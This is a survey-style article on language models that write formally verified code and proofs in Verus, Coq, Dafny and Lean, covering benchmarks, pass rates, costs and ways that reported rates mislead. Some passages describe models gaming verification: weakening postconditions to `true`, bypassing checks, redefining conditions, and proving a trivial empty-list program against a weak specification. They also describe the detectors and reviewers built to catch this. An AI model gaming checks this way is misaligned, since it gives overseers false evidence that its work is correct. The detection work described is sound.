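AutoVerus, built mainly around loops, solved 20% of the tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues extended it with a planner and many more specialised prompts. They compared this structured agent with an ordinary coding agent that had a short prompt, Verus, the Verus standard library and a tool to detect cheating. Times and costs are averages per task.

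| Model | Coding agent | Time (min) | Cost | Structured agent | Time (min) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 3.3 | $0.81 | 41% | 12.8 | $0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 3.7 | $1.30 | 56% | 12.7 | $0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 9.2 | $6.65 | 58% | 7.1 | $1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 7.2 | $5.61 | 67% | 6.9 | $1.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 15.3 | $13.65 | not run | | |

The expert guidance that doubled GPT-4o's score in 2024 still helped o4-mini, but the stronger Claude models did worse with it, partly because the structured agent moves in small steps and stops after 20 minutes. On one memory-allocation function, Sonnet 4.5 found the proof only after that limit with the structured agent, but with the coding agent it wrote a 53-line change and finished in two and a half minutes.

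Opus 4.5 solved 797 tasks at about $14.50 per verified function. That is more than 50 times the cost for AutoVerus on Verus-Bench, although the proofs are far larger. Memorisation does not seem to explain the result, because Opus 4.5 solved 93% of the tasks from the operating system Atmosphere, one of the projects, which was not public when the models were trained.

None of these experiments gives a result directly comparable to AutoVerus' 91.3% on the original Verus-Bench. In the closest test, Sonnet 4.5 in the plain coding agent proved 92% of 74 tasks from HumanEval-Verus, another collection of small programs.

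### One step at a time or a whole proof

Proof assistants allow a different way of working. The following Coq proof shows that the sum of two joined lists is the sum of the first plus the sum of the second:

```
Theorem sum_app : forall l1 l2,
  sum (l1 ++ l2) = sum l1 + sum l2.
Proof.
  intros l1 l2. induction l1 as [| x t IH]; simpl.
  - reflexivity.
  - rewrite IH. lia.
Qed.
```

A single-step system gives the model the current goal, and the model generates only the next tactic. After `induction`, Coq displays one goal for the empty list and another for a list that starts with x and continues with t. In the second goal, `rewrite IH` replaces the sum of t joined to l2 with the sum of t plus the sum of l2. `lia` then proves the remaining arithmetic. If a tactic fails or doesn't lead to a proof, the system goes back and tries another.

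The model always receives the exact goal, but every step requires at least one model call. The search can also grow quickly. Four suggestions at each of ten steps give about a million possible sequences, so the system has to abandon poor branches early.

A whole-proof system has the model generate the complete script at once, then repairs it in a loop. One model call may be enough, but the model has to predict every intermediate goal without seeing it. Baldur, a 2023 system for Isabelle, works this way. COPRA instead searches tactic by tactic. Rango, a 2024 system for Coq, retrieves relevant proofs as it works and uses them to guide the proof it is writing.

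Verus largely requires the whole-proof approach. Chen and colleagues explain that the solver tries to prove a function as a whole, and that it is hard to tell whether an annotation in a failed proof was useful. AutoVerus estimates progress by counting verified functions and errors. These counts can mislead on larger proofs, where splitting one difficult claim into several easy ones often helps but temporarily raises the number of errors.

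Recent coding agents mix the two approaches. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how a developer of CertiRocq, a verified compiler, used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove one of the compiler's program transformations correct. The agent planned the proof, wrote outlines and helper lemmas, compiled them and worked through the errors, sometimes for hours unattended. It produced about 7,800 lines of Coq in roughly 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand.

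The developer wrote none of the proof but chose which part to work on next and explained the reasoning in words when the agent got stuck. The agent also had a finished proof of a related transformation to imitate and instructions in the first prompt to use the same technique. Line counts may also overstate how much the agent did, because in the Verus experiments Sonnet 4.5 added a median of 24 lines to tasks that people had proved with 9.

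This single success shows that an agent can complete a long Coq proof when an expert is available and a similar proof already exists. It gives no pass rate, because it is one proof that the developer chose, and no price per theorem, because the developer paid for a subscription.

### What a finished project supplies

A benchmark of theorems from a finished Coq or Verus project gives the model a lot of help, even with the proofs removed. The project's developers have already chosen definitions that make the proofs manageable and broken large theorems into lemmas, whose statements can reveal the main idea of a proof. Every theorem is also known to be provable from the project's existing definitions and lemmas. On a new project, someone has to do all of this work first, usually with several false starts.

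Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues measured part of this effect on 460 of their tasks where the human proof used helper lemmas. The model could normally use the statements of these lemmas. When they removed the lemmas, Opus 4.5's pass rate fell from 92% to 87%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 71% to 57%.

The larger change for Opus 4.5 was in cost, which averaged $52 per task without the lemmas, compared with $13.65 over the full benchmark. The 460 tasks come from a somewhat harder mix of projects, but this explains little of the rise, because weighting each project's original average by its share of the 460 tasks gives only about $15.

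Withholding lemmas had the greatest effect on Anvil's controller for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines. Opus 4.5 solved 83% of its tasks with lemmas available. Without them, it solved 41% of the 58 tasks whose human proofs had used them, at an average of $96 each. These proofs often require strengthening a claim until it is true at every step of the system's operation, and a model has to find the stronger claim itself.

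Even 87% is probably optimistic for a new project, because the model is still given the definitions and the specification of each target function. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that in a large system, choosing the specification of one function can be part of proving another.

Atmosphere was a direct test because its developers had not finished verifying it. Sonnet 4.5 completed a file with ten unproved lemmas in 12 minutes for $11, but five of the lemmas first needed changes to their statements, which the developers confirmed. One original statement was that removing the first element of a sequence leaves no other element equal to it, which is false for a sequence such as 1, 1. Benchmarks made from finished proofs do not contain errors like this.

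Sonnet 4.5 also completed 23 of 25 other unfinished proofs in Atmosphere, at an average of $8.45 and 13.5 minutes. For 17 of the 25, people had already written much of the proof. Sonnet 4.5 finished 16 of these when given the partial proof and 6 when starting from scratch.

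## Writing code and proof together from a specification

A model that writes the code as well as the proof can also fail by writing code that does not meet the specification, since no annotation will make that code verify. The vericoding benchmark, which Bursuc and colleagues released in September 2025, tests models on this task with 12,504 specifications. Of these, 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean.

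### Collecting and translating the specifications

Bursuc and colleagues took many of the specifications from existing verification benchmarks, including DafnyBench, VERINA, CLEVER and VerifiedCogen, a set of Verus programs from JetBrains Research. They deleted the code and proofs from these. Other tasks began as Python exercises from HumanEval and APPS, a larger collection of programming problems. A language model wrote formal specifications for these exercises, which had none. Two more sets came from the documentation of NumPy, Python's library for numerical arrays.

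The researchers wrote one set, BigNum, from scratch. It covers 13 operations that cryptographic software performs on very large integers. They turned these into 62 tasks by varying which helper functions the model receives.

Most tasks exist in all three languages because a model translated them. It needed to translate only the specification, and it tried again when the verifier returned errors. A model judge then compared each translation with its source to catch shortcuts, such as replacing a difficult postcondition with `true`. The researchers also inspected a random sample by hand, though some weak and mistranslated specifications remained. They count 6,174 specifications as new, including translations of older tasks. After they dropped files that did not compile or failed other checks, 10,868 tasks remained for the experiments.

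Nine general-purpose models attempted the tasks using the repair loop described earlier, without extra training or search tools. They had five attempts per task (ten on BigNum).

### Pass rates by language and source

The headline success rates are 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, and most tasks had up to 45 attempts across all the models. The best single model in Dafny was Claude Opus 4.1, which solved 67.5% of tasks. GPT-5 was the best in Verus and Lean, where it solved 30.9% and 17.9%. These lower figures are a better starting point for someone who plans to run one model.

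In Dafny, the leading models had similar success rates. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, reached 66.9%, almost the same as Opus 4.1. In Lean, GPT-5-mini succeeded on only 5.7% of tasks and Opus 4.1 on 10.7%, both well behind GPT-5.

The table shows the best overall model for each language next to the union.

| Source | Dafny, Opus 4.1 | Dafny, union | Verus, GPT-5 | Verus, union | Lean, GPT-5 | Lean, union |
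|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiedCogen | 90.7% | 95.9% | 49.4% | 77.9% | 34.9% | 44.2% |
| VERINA | 73.2% | 87.3% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| HumanEval (CLEVER in Lean) | 71.6% | 93.2% | 15.5% | 26.1% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| DafnyBench | 67.0% | 71.9% | 18.3% | 34.8% | 32.0% | 34.1% |
| APPS | 66.6% | 83.0% | 26.5% | 38.8% | 18.4% | 38.5% |
| NumPy triples | 64.9% | 77.9% | 47.5% | 55.8% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
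| NumPy simple | 60.3% | 75.9% | 18.9% | 37.9% | 45.8% | 52.5% |
| BigNum | 14.5% | 48.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| All | 67.5% | 82.2% | 30.9% | 44.3% | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Weighting the Dafny union rates by the number of tasks from each source gives about 80%, slightly below the published 82.2%. The same calculation for Verus and Lean matches the published totals.

The NumPy triples are hard only in Lean. They state each specification as a Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, and the Lean versions use `mvcgen`, a feature new in 2025. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the 7.6% to its novelty. The simple NumPy set gives this some support, since it uses ordinary Lean theorems and has the highest Lean pass rate of any source. But it has only 59 tasks, and some of their specifications are weak; one requires only that the result of a convolution have the right length.

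The NumPy triples also account for most of the gap between GPT-5's success rates in Verus and Lean. Without them, it would have solved about 25% of the tasks in Verus and 22% in Lean, instead of 31% and 18%.

BigNum is hard in all three languages, even with twice as many attempts. In one task, the model must write a program that takes two lists of binary digits and returns a list whose value is the sum of their values. The specification defines the value of a list as the first digit plus twice the value of the rest. A program that adds digit by digit must handle the carry, and its proof must relate each partial result to this recursive definition.

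In Dafny and Verus, the function that defines a list's integer value exists only for specifications, so the code cannot use it to convert both lists to integers, add them and convert the answer back. Lean allows this in these tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) shows Claude Opus 4.7 attempting it on a similar BigNum task. The Lean success rate for BigNum may therefore reflect an easier task than the Dafny rate does.

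### Why Dafny scores higher than Verus and Lean

Bursuc and colleagues offer several explanations for the language gap but did not test them experimentally. Other results make some of these explanations more plausible than others.

Solver automation is the most obvious explanation for the gap between Dafny and Lean, but it cannot explain why Verus, which also relies on a solver, has results closer to Lean's than to Dafny's. Dafny's solver does much of the proof that a model has to write out in Lean. This fits the observation by Bursuc and colleagues that models write implementations easily and struggle with proofs.

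For Verus, they point to overflow checks on machine integers and to proof-only types, which also caused trouble for AutoVerus. Translating tasks into Verus probably made the problem worse. An automatic quality check flagged faulty use of proof-only types in 150 of the 440 Verus tasks that came from DafnyBench, and GPT-5 solved only 18.3% of that set.

Training data is another possible explanation. Verus code is scarce, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models have learned Lean mainly from mathematics rather than from programs. Testing this would require training similar models on different amounts of each language.

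AlphaVerus, a system that Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck published in late 2024, was an early attempt to get around the shortage of Verus examples. It translates Dafny programs into Verus, revises them using the verifier's feedback, and reuses the verified programs as examples in later prompts. Each translation must be a whole program that verifies in Verus, whereas the vericoding translator only had to carry over a specification.

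Another explanation is that the models rarely saw Lean's proof state, which lists the remaining goals and available facts. The prompts may also have mattered. Bursuc and colleagues did not fully optimise them and say the Lean prompt might have benefited from examples of newer tactics such as `grind`.

A 2026 experiment by Yao shows that the set-up has a large effect on success rates. Yao reran 423 of the Lean tasks, from VERINA, VerifiedCogen and BigNum. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them in the original repair loop with reasoning turned off. Yao then turned reasoning on, kept all attempts in one conversation and gave the model a search tool for Lean's mathematics library. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% with ten model calls per task and 95.0% with 50.

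Much of the low Lean score in 2025 was therefore not due to a fixed limit of the language. But Yao made the changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Yao also did not test them in Dafny or Verus, where they might have helped too.

Poor translation into Lean cannot be the main cause of the gap. People wrote or checked the VERINA specifications in Lean, and the models combined still solved only 25% of them, compared with 87% of the Dafny translations. The true difference could be smaller, because a Dafny translation that loses a requirement makes the task easier.

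### Adding a plain-language description

Bursuc and colleagues used the plain-language descriptions that come with the VERINA tasks to test whether such text helps a model that already has the formal specification. They found no significant improvement, and the average result was slightly worse. In Dafny, GPT-5's success rate fell from 76.4% to 68.8%, and the share of tasks solved by at least one model fell from 87.3% to 86.6%. In Verus, that share fell from 46.8% to 37.8%. A few models improved slightly, and some of the changes may be due to chance, since a model's answers can vary between runs. The test covered only Dafny and Verus, and only one set of short tasks.

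In the opposite experiment, reported in *VERINA*, adding the formal specification to the description led models to write correct code more often. For small functions like these, a complete specification seems to contain nearly everything useful in the description, plus details the description leaves unspecified.

### Scoring specification, code and proof separately

Someone usually has to write the specification first. *VERINA*, which appeared in May 2025, uses 189 Lean tasks to measure this step separately from the code and the proof. Of these, 108 come from two older Dafny collections, and the other 81, which are generally harder, come from students' coursework.

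The harness runs the model's code on tests, and Lean checks its proofs. A specification is harder to score, because two correct ones can look quite different. *VERINA* compares the model's version with a reference. Let P and Q be the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the model's:

- P′ is sound if P implies P′, and complete if P′ implies P.
- Q′ is sound if P and Q′ together imply Q, and complete if P and Q together imply Q′.

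A specification is sound if it rejects every wrong program and complete if it accepts every correct one. The Dafny tutorial's weak postcondition for absolute value is complete but unsound, because it allows wrong answers as well as all the correct ones.

The harness first has a language model try to prove these implications. These attempts are rarely conclusive, so the harness usually falls back on tests, with a median of five correct examples and 12 deliberately wrong ones per task. A specification that passes could still be wrong in a case the tests miss.

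With one try per task, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, but it proved the reference code correct for only 4.9%. When models had to do all three, the best result was 3.2%. A success required a proof that the model's code met the reference specification, so a model could not make the task easier by writing a weak specification.

Goedel Prover V2, an open model trained to prove theorems, did better, completing 11.2% of the proofs in one try and 20.1% after 64 rounds of error feedback. The models tested both ways solved more tasks with error feedback than with the same number of independent attempts.

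In Yao's 2026 tests, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the VERINA tasks with ten calls. With 50 calls, it failed on about 21 of the 423 tasks in a wider set that includes VERINA, so it must have solved at least 89% of the VERINA tasks. Both results are far above o3's 4.9%, but o3 had to prove the reference code correct, while GPT-5.4 could write its own code to suit the proof. GPT-5.4 did not have to write the specification in either test.

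Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, used a stricter test of specifications. Their 161 problems come from HumanEval. The model writes a specification from the description, without seeing the reference, and then has to prove in Lean that the two are equivalent:

∀f. (∀x. S(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. R(f, x))

Here S is the model's specification and R is the reference specification. The formula means that any program f that meets one of them on all inputs x also meets the other. In a second stage, the model writes code and proves that the code meets the reference. With a limit of ten minutes, the best methods in 2025 completed both stages for one of 161 problems. They completed the specification stage for at most three problems and the code and proof stage for at most 14.

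A year later, coding agents did far better. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave three agents one attempt at each problem, with access to Lean's proof state and library search. They also audited the benchmark and found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. Other defects make four problems impossible to complete. Two of the four depend on unsolved mathematical questions, one about the Collatz sequence and one about prime Fibonacci numbers. Thakur's team reviewed and accepted every finding.

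| Agent | Code and proof, all 161 | Code and proof, 78 sound problems | Both stages, all 161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 105 (65.2%) | 72 (92.3%) | 56 (34.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 104 (64.6%) | 70 (89.7%) | 55 (34.2%) |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenHands | 77 (47.8%) | 53 (67.9%) | 35 (21.7%) |

Opus 4.6 completed both stages for 59 problems, the highest score for a single agent, in an extra run where it could propose several specifications for the same description.

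The first column also gives one of the closest comparisons with the vericoding benchmark, which used the same 161 specifications in Lean. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 3.7% of them in the plain repair loop, and all nine models together solved 8.1%. GPT-5.4 solved 65.2%, but it is a newer model and had better tools and far more steps per attempt. Sosso and colleagues had also corrected some typos and test cases.

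The low scores for both stages come mostly from specifications that do not match the reference. In its first run, Opus 4.6 proved equivalence for 59 problems and ran out of time on four. For 66 others, it reported that the reference was wrong, and for 22 it reported that the description allowed two reasonable readings, for example about inputs outside the normal range. Asking for several candidate specifications resolved few of these cases.

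When the agents instead proved their code against their own specifications, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 151 of the 157 problems that can be completed (96.2%). That figure counts only specifications that Opus 4.6 had judged to be valid readings of the description. Sosso and colleagues inspected those judgements, but nobody outside their team confirmed them.

### Lean tasks made from Python

Python exercises can be turned into many more Lean tasks, but the specifications tend to be less reliable. Dougherty and Mehta published FVAPPS in early 2025, with 4,715 tasks that language models generated from APPS problems. The model being tested receives the theorem statements and must write the code and proofs, often for several functions that work together. One task requires functions that insert and remove heap elements, and a proof that removing the elements one by one gives a sorted list.

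Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) report in *VeriBench* that, in the first results, Claude Sonnet proved 30% of the theorems and Gemini 1.5 Pro proved 18.5%. Bursuc and colleagues ran 4,006 of the tasks later in 2025. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 12.7%, and at least one model solved 41.8%. The first results count theorems and the later ones count whole tasks, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

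Bursuc and colleagues left FVAPPS out of their 27% for Lean because its specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. FVAPPS makes up nearly two-thirds of the Lean tasks they ran, and including it would have raised the Lean union to about 36%.

VeriBench gives an agent even less help, only a Python file with a short description, working code and tests. The agent has to translate the program into Lean, decide what to prove about it, and prove it. The 2026 version has 884 tasks, from textbook algorithms to security exercises, but the main scores cover only 176 reference files.

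Miranda and colleagues combine three measures, each between 0 and 1: whether the file compiles (C), whether the proofs are complete (V), and how well the theorems match those in a reference file (T). The score is the geometric mean of these measures, (C × V × T)^(1/3), rather than a pass rate, and it is low if any one of them is low. GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 0.29, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code 0.22, and Leanstral v2 0.10.

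Every file from Codex and Claude Code compiled, but their theorems scored at most 0.105 for matching the reference. Miranda and colleagues conclude that choosing the right theorem is at least as hard as finding its proof.

The evidence for this is weaker than a formal check would provide, because another language model judges the match. Miranda and colleagues compared a different model's ratings with human ones and found a moderate correlation of 0.61, but they did not calibrate the judge that produced the scores. The CLEVER audit also suggests that some of the mismatches may be reasonable theorems that differ from the reference.

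### AxDafny on competition problems

Language models seem much less successful at Dafny tasks when the programming itself is difficult. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues released LCB-Pro-Dafny, a set of 250 tasks (100 easy, 100 medium and 50 hard) from LiveCodeBench-Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems. The model receives the original problem text, a method signature and a formal specification.

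Models helped draft the specifications, and people reviewed them. A model acting as judge flagged 14 that did not match the problem text, and the researchers corrected these before release. They also checked programs that return a constant or an empty result against the specifications. None passed verification on the 234 tasks where the check was possible, so such trivial programs do not seem to satisfy the specifications.

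The AxDafny agent has up to 20 attempts at each task. In each attempt, a proposer model writes a complete Dafny file. The harness then checks that all the original preconditions and postconditions are still there and searches for commands that bypass verification. Dafny runs next and returns the location of each failed proof, sometimes with a counterexample (values for which a condition fails). Finally, a reviewer model looks for cheating that the fixed checks would miss, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

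If the file fails, the proposer receives the whole previous attempt, including its reasoning and the feedback. For older attempts, it receives only a page of notes on the lessons so far, which a model rewrites after each round.

| Difficulty | Tasks | AxDafny, up to 20 attempts | GPT-5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75% | 13% |
| Medium | 100 | 52% | 14% |
| Hard | 50 | 28% | 4% |
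| All | 250 | 56.4% | 11.6% |

GPT-5.5 produced verified solutions to 11.6% of these competition problems in a single attempt, compared with about 54% on DafnyBench. The gap doesn't measure how much harder it is to write both code and proof for the same program, because the competition problems also require finding an algorithm.

The improvement from 11.6% to 56.4% combines the effects of repeated attempts, error messages, the reviewer and the notes. Breen and colleagues did not run GPT-5.5 in a plain repair loop on these tasks, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from AxDafny's particular design.

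The success rate also depends on the model and its reasoning effort. In a separate comparison on the easy tasks, AxDafny verified 86% with GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, 77% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75% with GPT-5.5 at low effort and 52% with Claude Opus 4.5. The 75% in the main results matches the low-effort setting, so the agent could probably have done better than 56.4% with the models then available.

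Breen and colleagues also compiled the verified programs to Python and ran them on the original competition tests. No program failed because of a wrong answer. Of the 75 verified easy programs, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. Of the 52 medium ones, 6 passed, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory.

On the easy and medium tasks together, AxDafny verified 127 out of 200 programs, and 38 of those 127 ran within the competition's limits. The specifications set no limit on running time, so the model could choose a slow algorithm with an easy proof. The compiler also causes some of the slowness, because Dafny's sets and maps run more slowly than Python's own.

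## Checking what a reported pass rate measures

Any error in a pass rate carries over into the estimated compute per verified program. If the reported rate is twice the true rate, the estimate will be half the true figure. Four things can distort a published rate: the specifications, missing rules against skipping the proof, the harness, and unstated run conditions. The specifications are worth checking first, because a proof of the wrong property is of little use even if the rest of the experiment was sound.

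### Specifications that miss the intended behaviour

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes from their vericoding experiments for each combination of language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. Those proofs were valid but did not establish what the original task asked for, so on these figures about 76% of passes prove the intended property.

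Let a be the average cost per task attempted, p the pass rate, and u the share of passes that prove the intended property. The cost per useful program is:

a / (p × u)

With u = 0.76, the cost per useful program is 1.32 times the cost per verified program. In the earlier example, $1.50 per verified program becomes about $1.97 per useful one. The correction does not apply to a score like the one Miranda and colleagues use for VeriBench, because that score already falls when the theorems are weak.

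The 76% comes from a small sample. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five programs for each of 25 combinations of language and source, so at most 125 out of thousands of successes. Even if this were a simple random sample, the true share of faulty specifications could easily be anywhere from 17% to 32%, which would raise the cost by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. It wasn't, because each combination contributed the same number of programs regardless of its size. For example, the models combined solved only three BigNum tasks in Verus, and those counted as much as the hundreds of APPS tasks solved in Dafny.

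The combined figure also hides differences between languages. Verus had many weak specifications, mostly because of faulty translation. In one Verus task, the functions that should split the input into lines and words return a dummy value, and the precondition is `true`. A project that writes its specifications directly in the language it uses avoids translation faults. If only the 9% applies, the cost rises by about 10%.

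Weak specifications also occur in hand-curated benchmarks, such as CLEVER by Thakur and colleagues. One of its tasks is to return the distinct elements of a list in sorted order. The specification requires the result to be sorted and to contain a number x exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. An empty result satisfies this for any input, because both sides of the condition are false for every x. In the vericoding experiments, a model wrote a program that always returns the empty list and proved that it meets the specification. The task file also contains a test, written as a comment, that this program would fail.

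A very short solution to a task that should take some work is therefore a warning sign. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into an automatic check in *DafnyCert*. They call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input, and strong if it allows exactly one for every valid input.

To show that a specification is strong, their tool writes a small Dafny method that calls the original twice with the same input and claims that the results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call using only the specification, so it can prove the claim only if the specification allows a single result. With P as the precondition and Q as the postcondition, it has to prove:

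P(x) ∧ Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) → y₁ = y₂

If this fails, the tool generates altered versions of the method's body and keeps those that Dafny still verifies. It then runs these and the original on the same inputs, aiming for 200 per method. A difference in output proves that the specification is weak. For example, one method should count the rungs missing from a ladder, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462, but a version that always returns 0 also passes verification.

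Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 verified methods from two collections and settled 91.3% of them automatically, in under a minute each on average. In the single-method files of VeriEquivBench, a set written by language models, they found that 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2%) were weak. That figure is weak evidence about other benchmarks, because the label meant only that a model had been asked for a strong specification. In the other collection, Dafny-Synthesis, which Misu, Lopes and colleagues derived from MBPP, people had judged each specification. Of the roughly 185 they labelled strong, 19 were weak, or about 10%.

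A simpler version of the check, which replaces the entire method body with default outputs, exposed 69% of a sample of 431 weak specifications. Some weak specifications are deliberate. For instance, a search method may be allowed to return any position where a key occurs. A strong specification can also describe the wrong behaviour, like one that Silva and colleagues found in Dafny-Synthesis. Someone therefore still has to compare the specification with the request.

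Specifications can also leave out requirements unrelated to the output, such as limits on time and memory. Of AxDafny's 127 verified competition programs, 38 ran within those limits. For a user who needs programs that do, the cost per useful program is 3.3 times the cost per verified one.

Other faults lower the pass rate by making a task impossible. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited about 10,000 problem statements from five Lean benchmarks of mathematical problems and their variants. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable proof of the fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its assumptions contradict each other. These counts are not error rates, because many problems appear in several variants.

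When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected some of the statements and tested provers again, they found that faults had raised some scores and lowered others. Several of the faults they describe could just as easily occur in a program specification. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0.

### Passes without a complete proof

A harness also has to reject answers that take a claim on trust, turn off checking or change protected parts of the file. The simplest method is a text search for such shortcuts, but it finds only the ones its designers thought of. Silva and colleagues use a stricter validator for their own certificates, which blanks out the regions where new text is allowed and requires the rest of the file to match, byte for byte, a copy regenerated from the original source. For Lean, Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend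 listing the axioms each finished proof depends on, which shows directly whether it relies on anything unproved.

Bursuc and colleagues found no cheating in their inspection that their validation had missed. If they inspected 125 programs at random, this would suggest that the true rate of missed cheating is below about 2.4%. False passes therefore seem to matter much less than bad specifications in that benchmark. This result does not carry over to experiments with weaker validation.

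Faults in the verifier can also cause false passes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let some proofs appear to succeed without the usual kernel check. It affected at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to prove theorems. The vericoding experiments used a release candidate of Lean 4.23.0, which came after the fix.

A pass on a task known to be impossible is a clear sign of inadequate validation, and so is a report that does not explain how the harness kept the specification unchanged. False passes affect the cost in the same way as weak specifications, so a reader who knows the share of false passes can include it in u.

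### Distortion by the harness

A harness can also make a capable model look incapable. The clearest example is the first stage of Yao's rerun of 423 Lean vericoding tasks. It tested ten newer models in the original repair loop, giving each model five attempts per task and up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

Yao turned reasoning off, partly because some models reached this limit before answering. GPT-5.5 often used all of it on reasoning and returned nothing, so Yao left it out. Gemini 3 Pro also reached the limit, and its reasoning could not be turned off. The comparison therefore omits some of the strongest models then available.

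The table shows six of the ten models. The 2025 rates are for the same 423 tasks.

| Model | Pass rate, reasoning off | Earlier model, 2025 | Replies with several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | GPT-5, 22.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | Claude Sonnet 4, 10.6% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | GPT-5-mini, 2.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.2% | 0% |
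| Grok 4.20 | 0% | Grok Code, 2.4% | 0.1% |

The last column matters because the harness read only the first block of code in each reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote a draft and then corrected it in the same reply, so the harness scored the draft. One reply contained 13 versions. On the other hand, Sonnet may have gained from working through the problem in its visible reply, and this working took up more than half of its output. "Reasoning off" therefore did not mean the same thing for every model, and it is unclear whether Sonnet's score is too high or too low.

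The three models that scored 0% almost never gave more than one answer, so ignored answers do not explain their scores. The lack of reasoning is a more likely cause. GPT-5.4-mini's 0% reflects the set-up far more than the model's ability, because it solved 36.6% of the same tasks in Yao's later agent harness with reasoning turned on, although that was not the only change.

The small gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is also weak evidence of slow progress. Bursuc and colleagues did not state the reasoning settings they used in 2025, so the older model may have run with reasoning on while the newer one ran with it off. They also allowed ten attempts on BigNum, compared with Yao's five.

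A score of zero, or a new model that does worse than its predecessor, is a reason to look at the raw replies. Even a dozen may show answers that were cut off or that the harness failed to read. Bursuc and colleagues attributed GPT-5's low DafnyBench score in the 2025 rerun to the token limit. Such errors affect each model differently, so the only remedy is to rerun the test with a better harness.

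### One model or several, and under what limits

A reported pass rate may combine the results of several models. The abstract of the vericoding paper reports that success on DafnyBench rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, but the 68% is for Claude 3 Opus alone, while the 96% counts every task that at least one of a group of models solved.

Cost per verified program depends heavily on whether a pass rate is for one model or for several models combined. Suppose that every model in the Dafny vericoding experiments costs the same amount, a, per task. Claude Opus 4.1 alone solves 67.5% of the tasks, so each verified program costs a / 0.675, or about 1.5a. When all nine models run on every task, at least one model solves 82.2% of the tasks, and each verified program costs 9a / 0.822, or about 11a. Giving each new model only the tasks that remain unsolved would be cheaper, but the cost would then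 depend on the order of the models.

If researchers publish individual results, readers can separate them by model. According to the project's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, Bursuc and colleagues have released the outcomes of all 55,397 vericoding experiments, along with their inspection reports.

A rate also needs its budget. In Yao's agent harness, GPT-5.4's pass rate depended heavily on whether it had ten calls or 50.

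The verifier's version matters because a new release may accept proofs that an older one rejected, or the reverse. Bursuc and colleagues report using Dafny 4.11.0, Lean 4.23.0-rc2 and the Verus release of 25 August 2025. The benchmark's version matters too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F, a set of mathematical problems, and say that papers often do not specify the version.

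If the solver has a time limit in seconds, a proof may pass on a fast computer and fail on a slow one. Z3 can instead limit the amount of work it does, which gives the same result on any machine, and Silva and colleagues used this kind of limit to check their certificates. Their search for weak specifications, however, had a time limit of five minutes per method. On 491 methods, a search using the full set of program changes exposed 381 weak specifications, fewer than the 402 exposed using only 12 kinds of change, because the full search ran out of time on 96 methods.

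### What a usable report contains

- The task: what the model received, what it had to write, and whether the answers were public before its training.
- The pass rate and number of tasks for each model separately, with any union given as an extra figure.
- The number of passes that someone compared with the intended behaviour, how they chose them, and how many fell short.
- The method for rejecting incomplete proofs and changes to the specification.
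- The number of attempts or model calls, the reasoning setting, the output limit, and the number of replies that were cut off or unreadable.
- The versions of the benchmark, verifier and libraries, and the limit on the solver.
- Total spending, including failures, and the outcome of every task.

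## Setting the number of attempts

Suppose a model has probability p of producing an accepted proof in one attempt, and that each attempt is independent of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Loughridge and colleagues found in 2024 that the best models passed about 54% of DafnyBench's programs on the first attempt, but levelled off near 65% after about five. If each attempt had an independent 54% chance of success, 79% of the programs would pass after two attempts and 98% after five.

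### Why the formula overestimates

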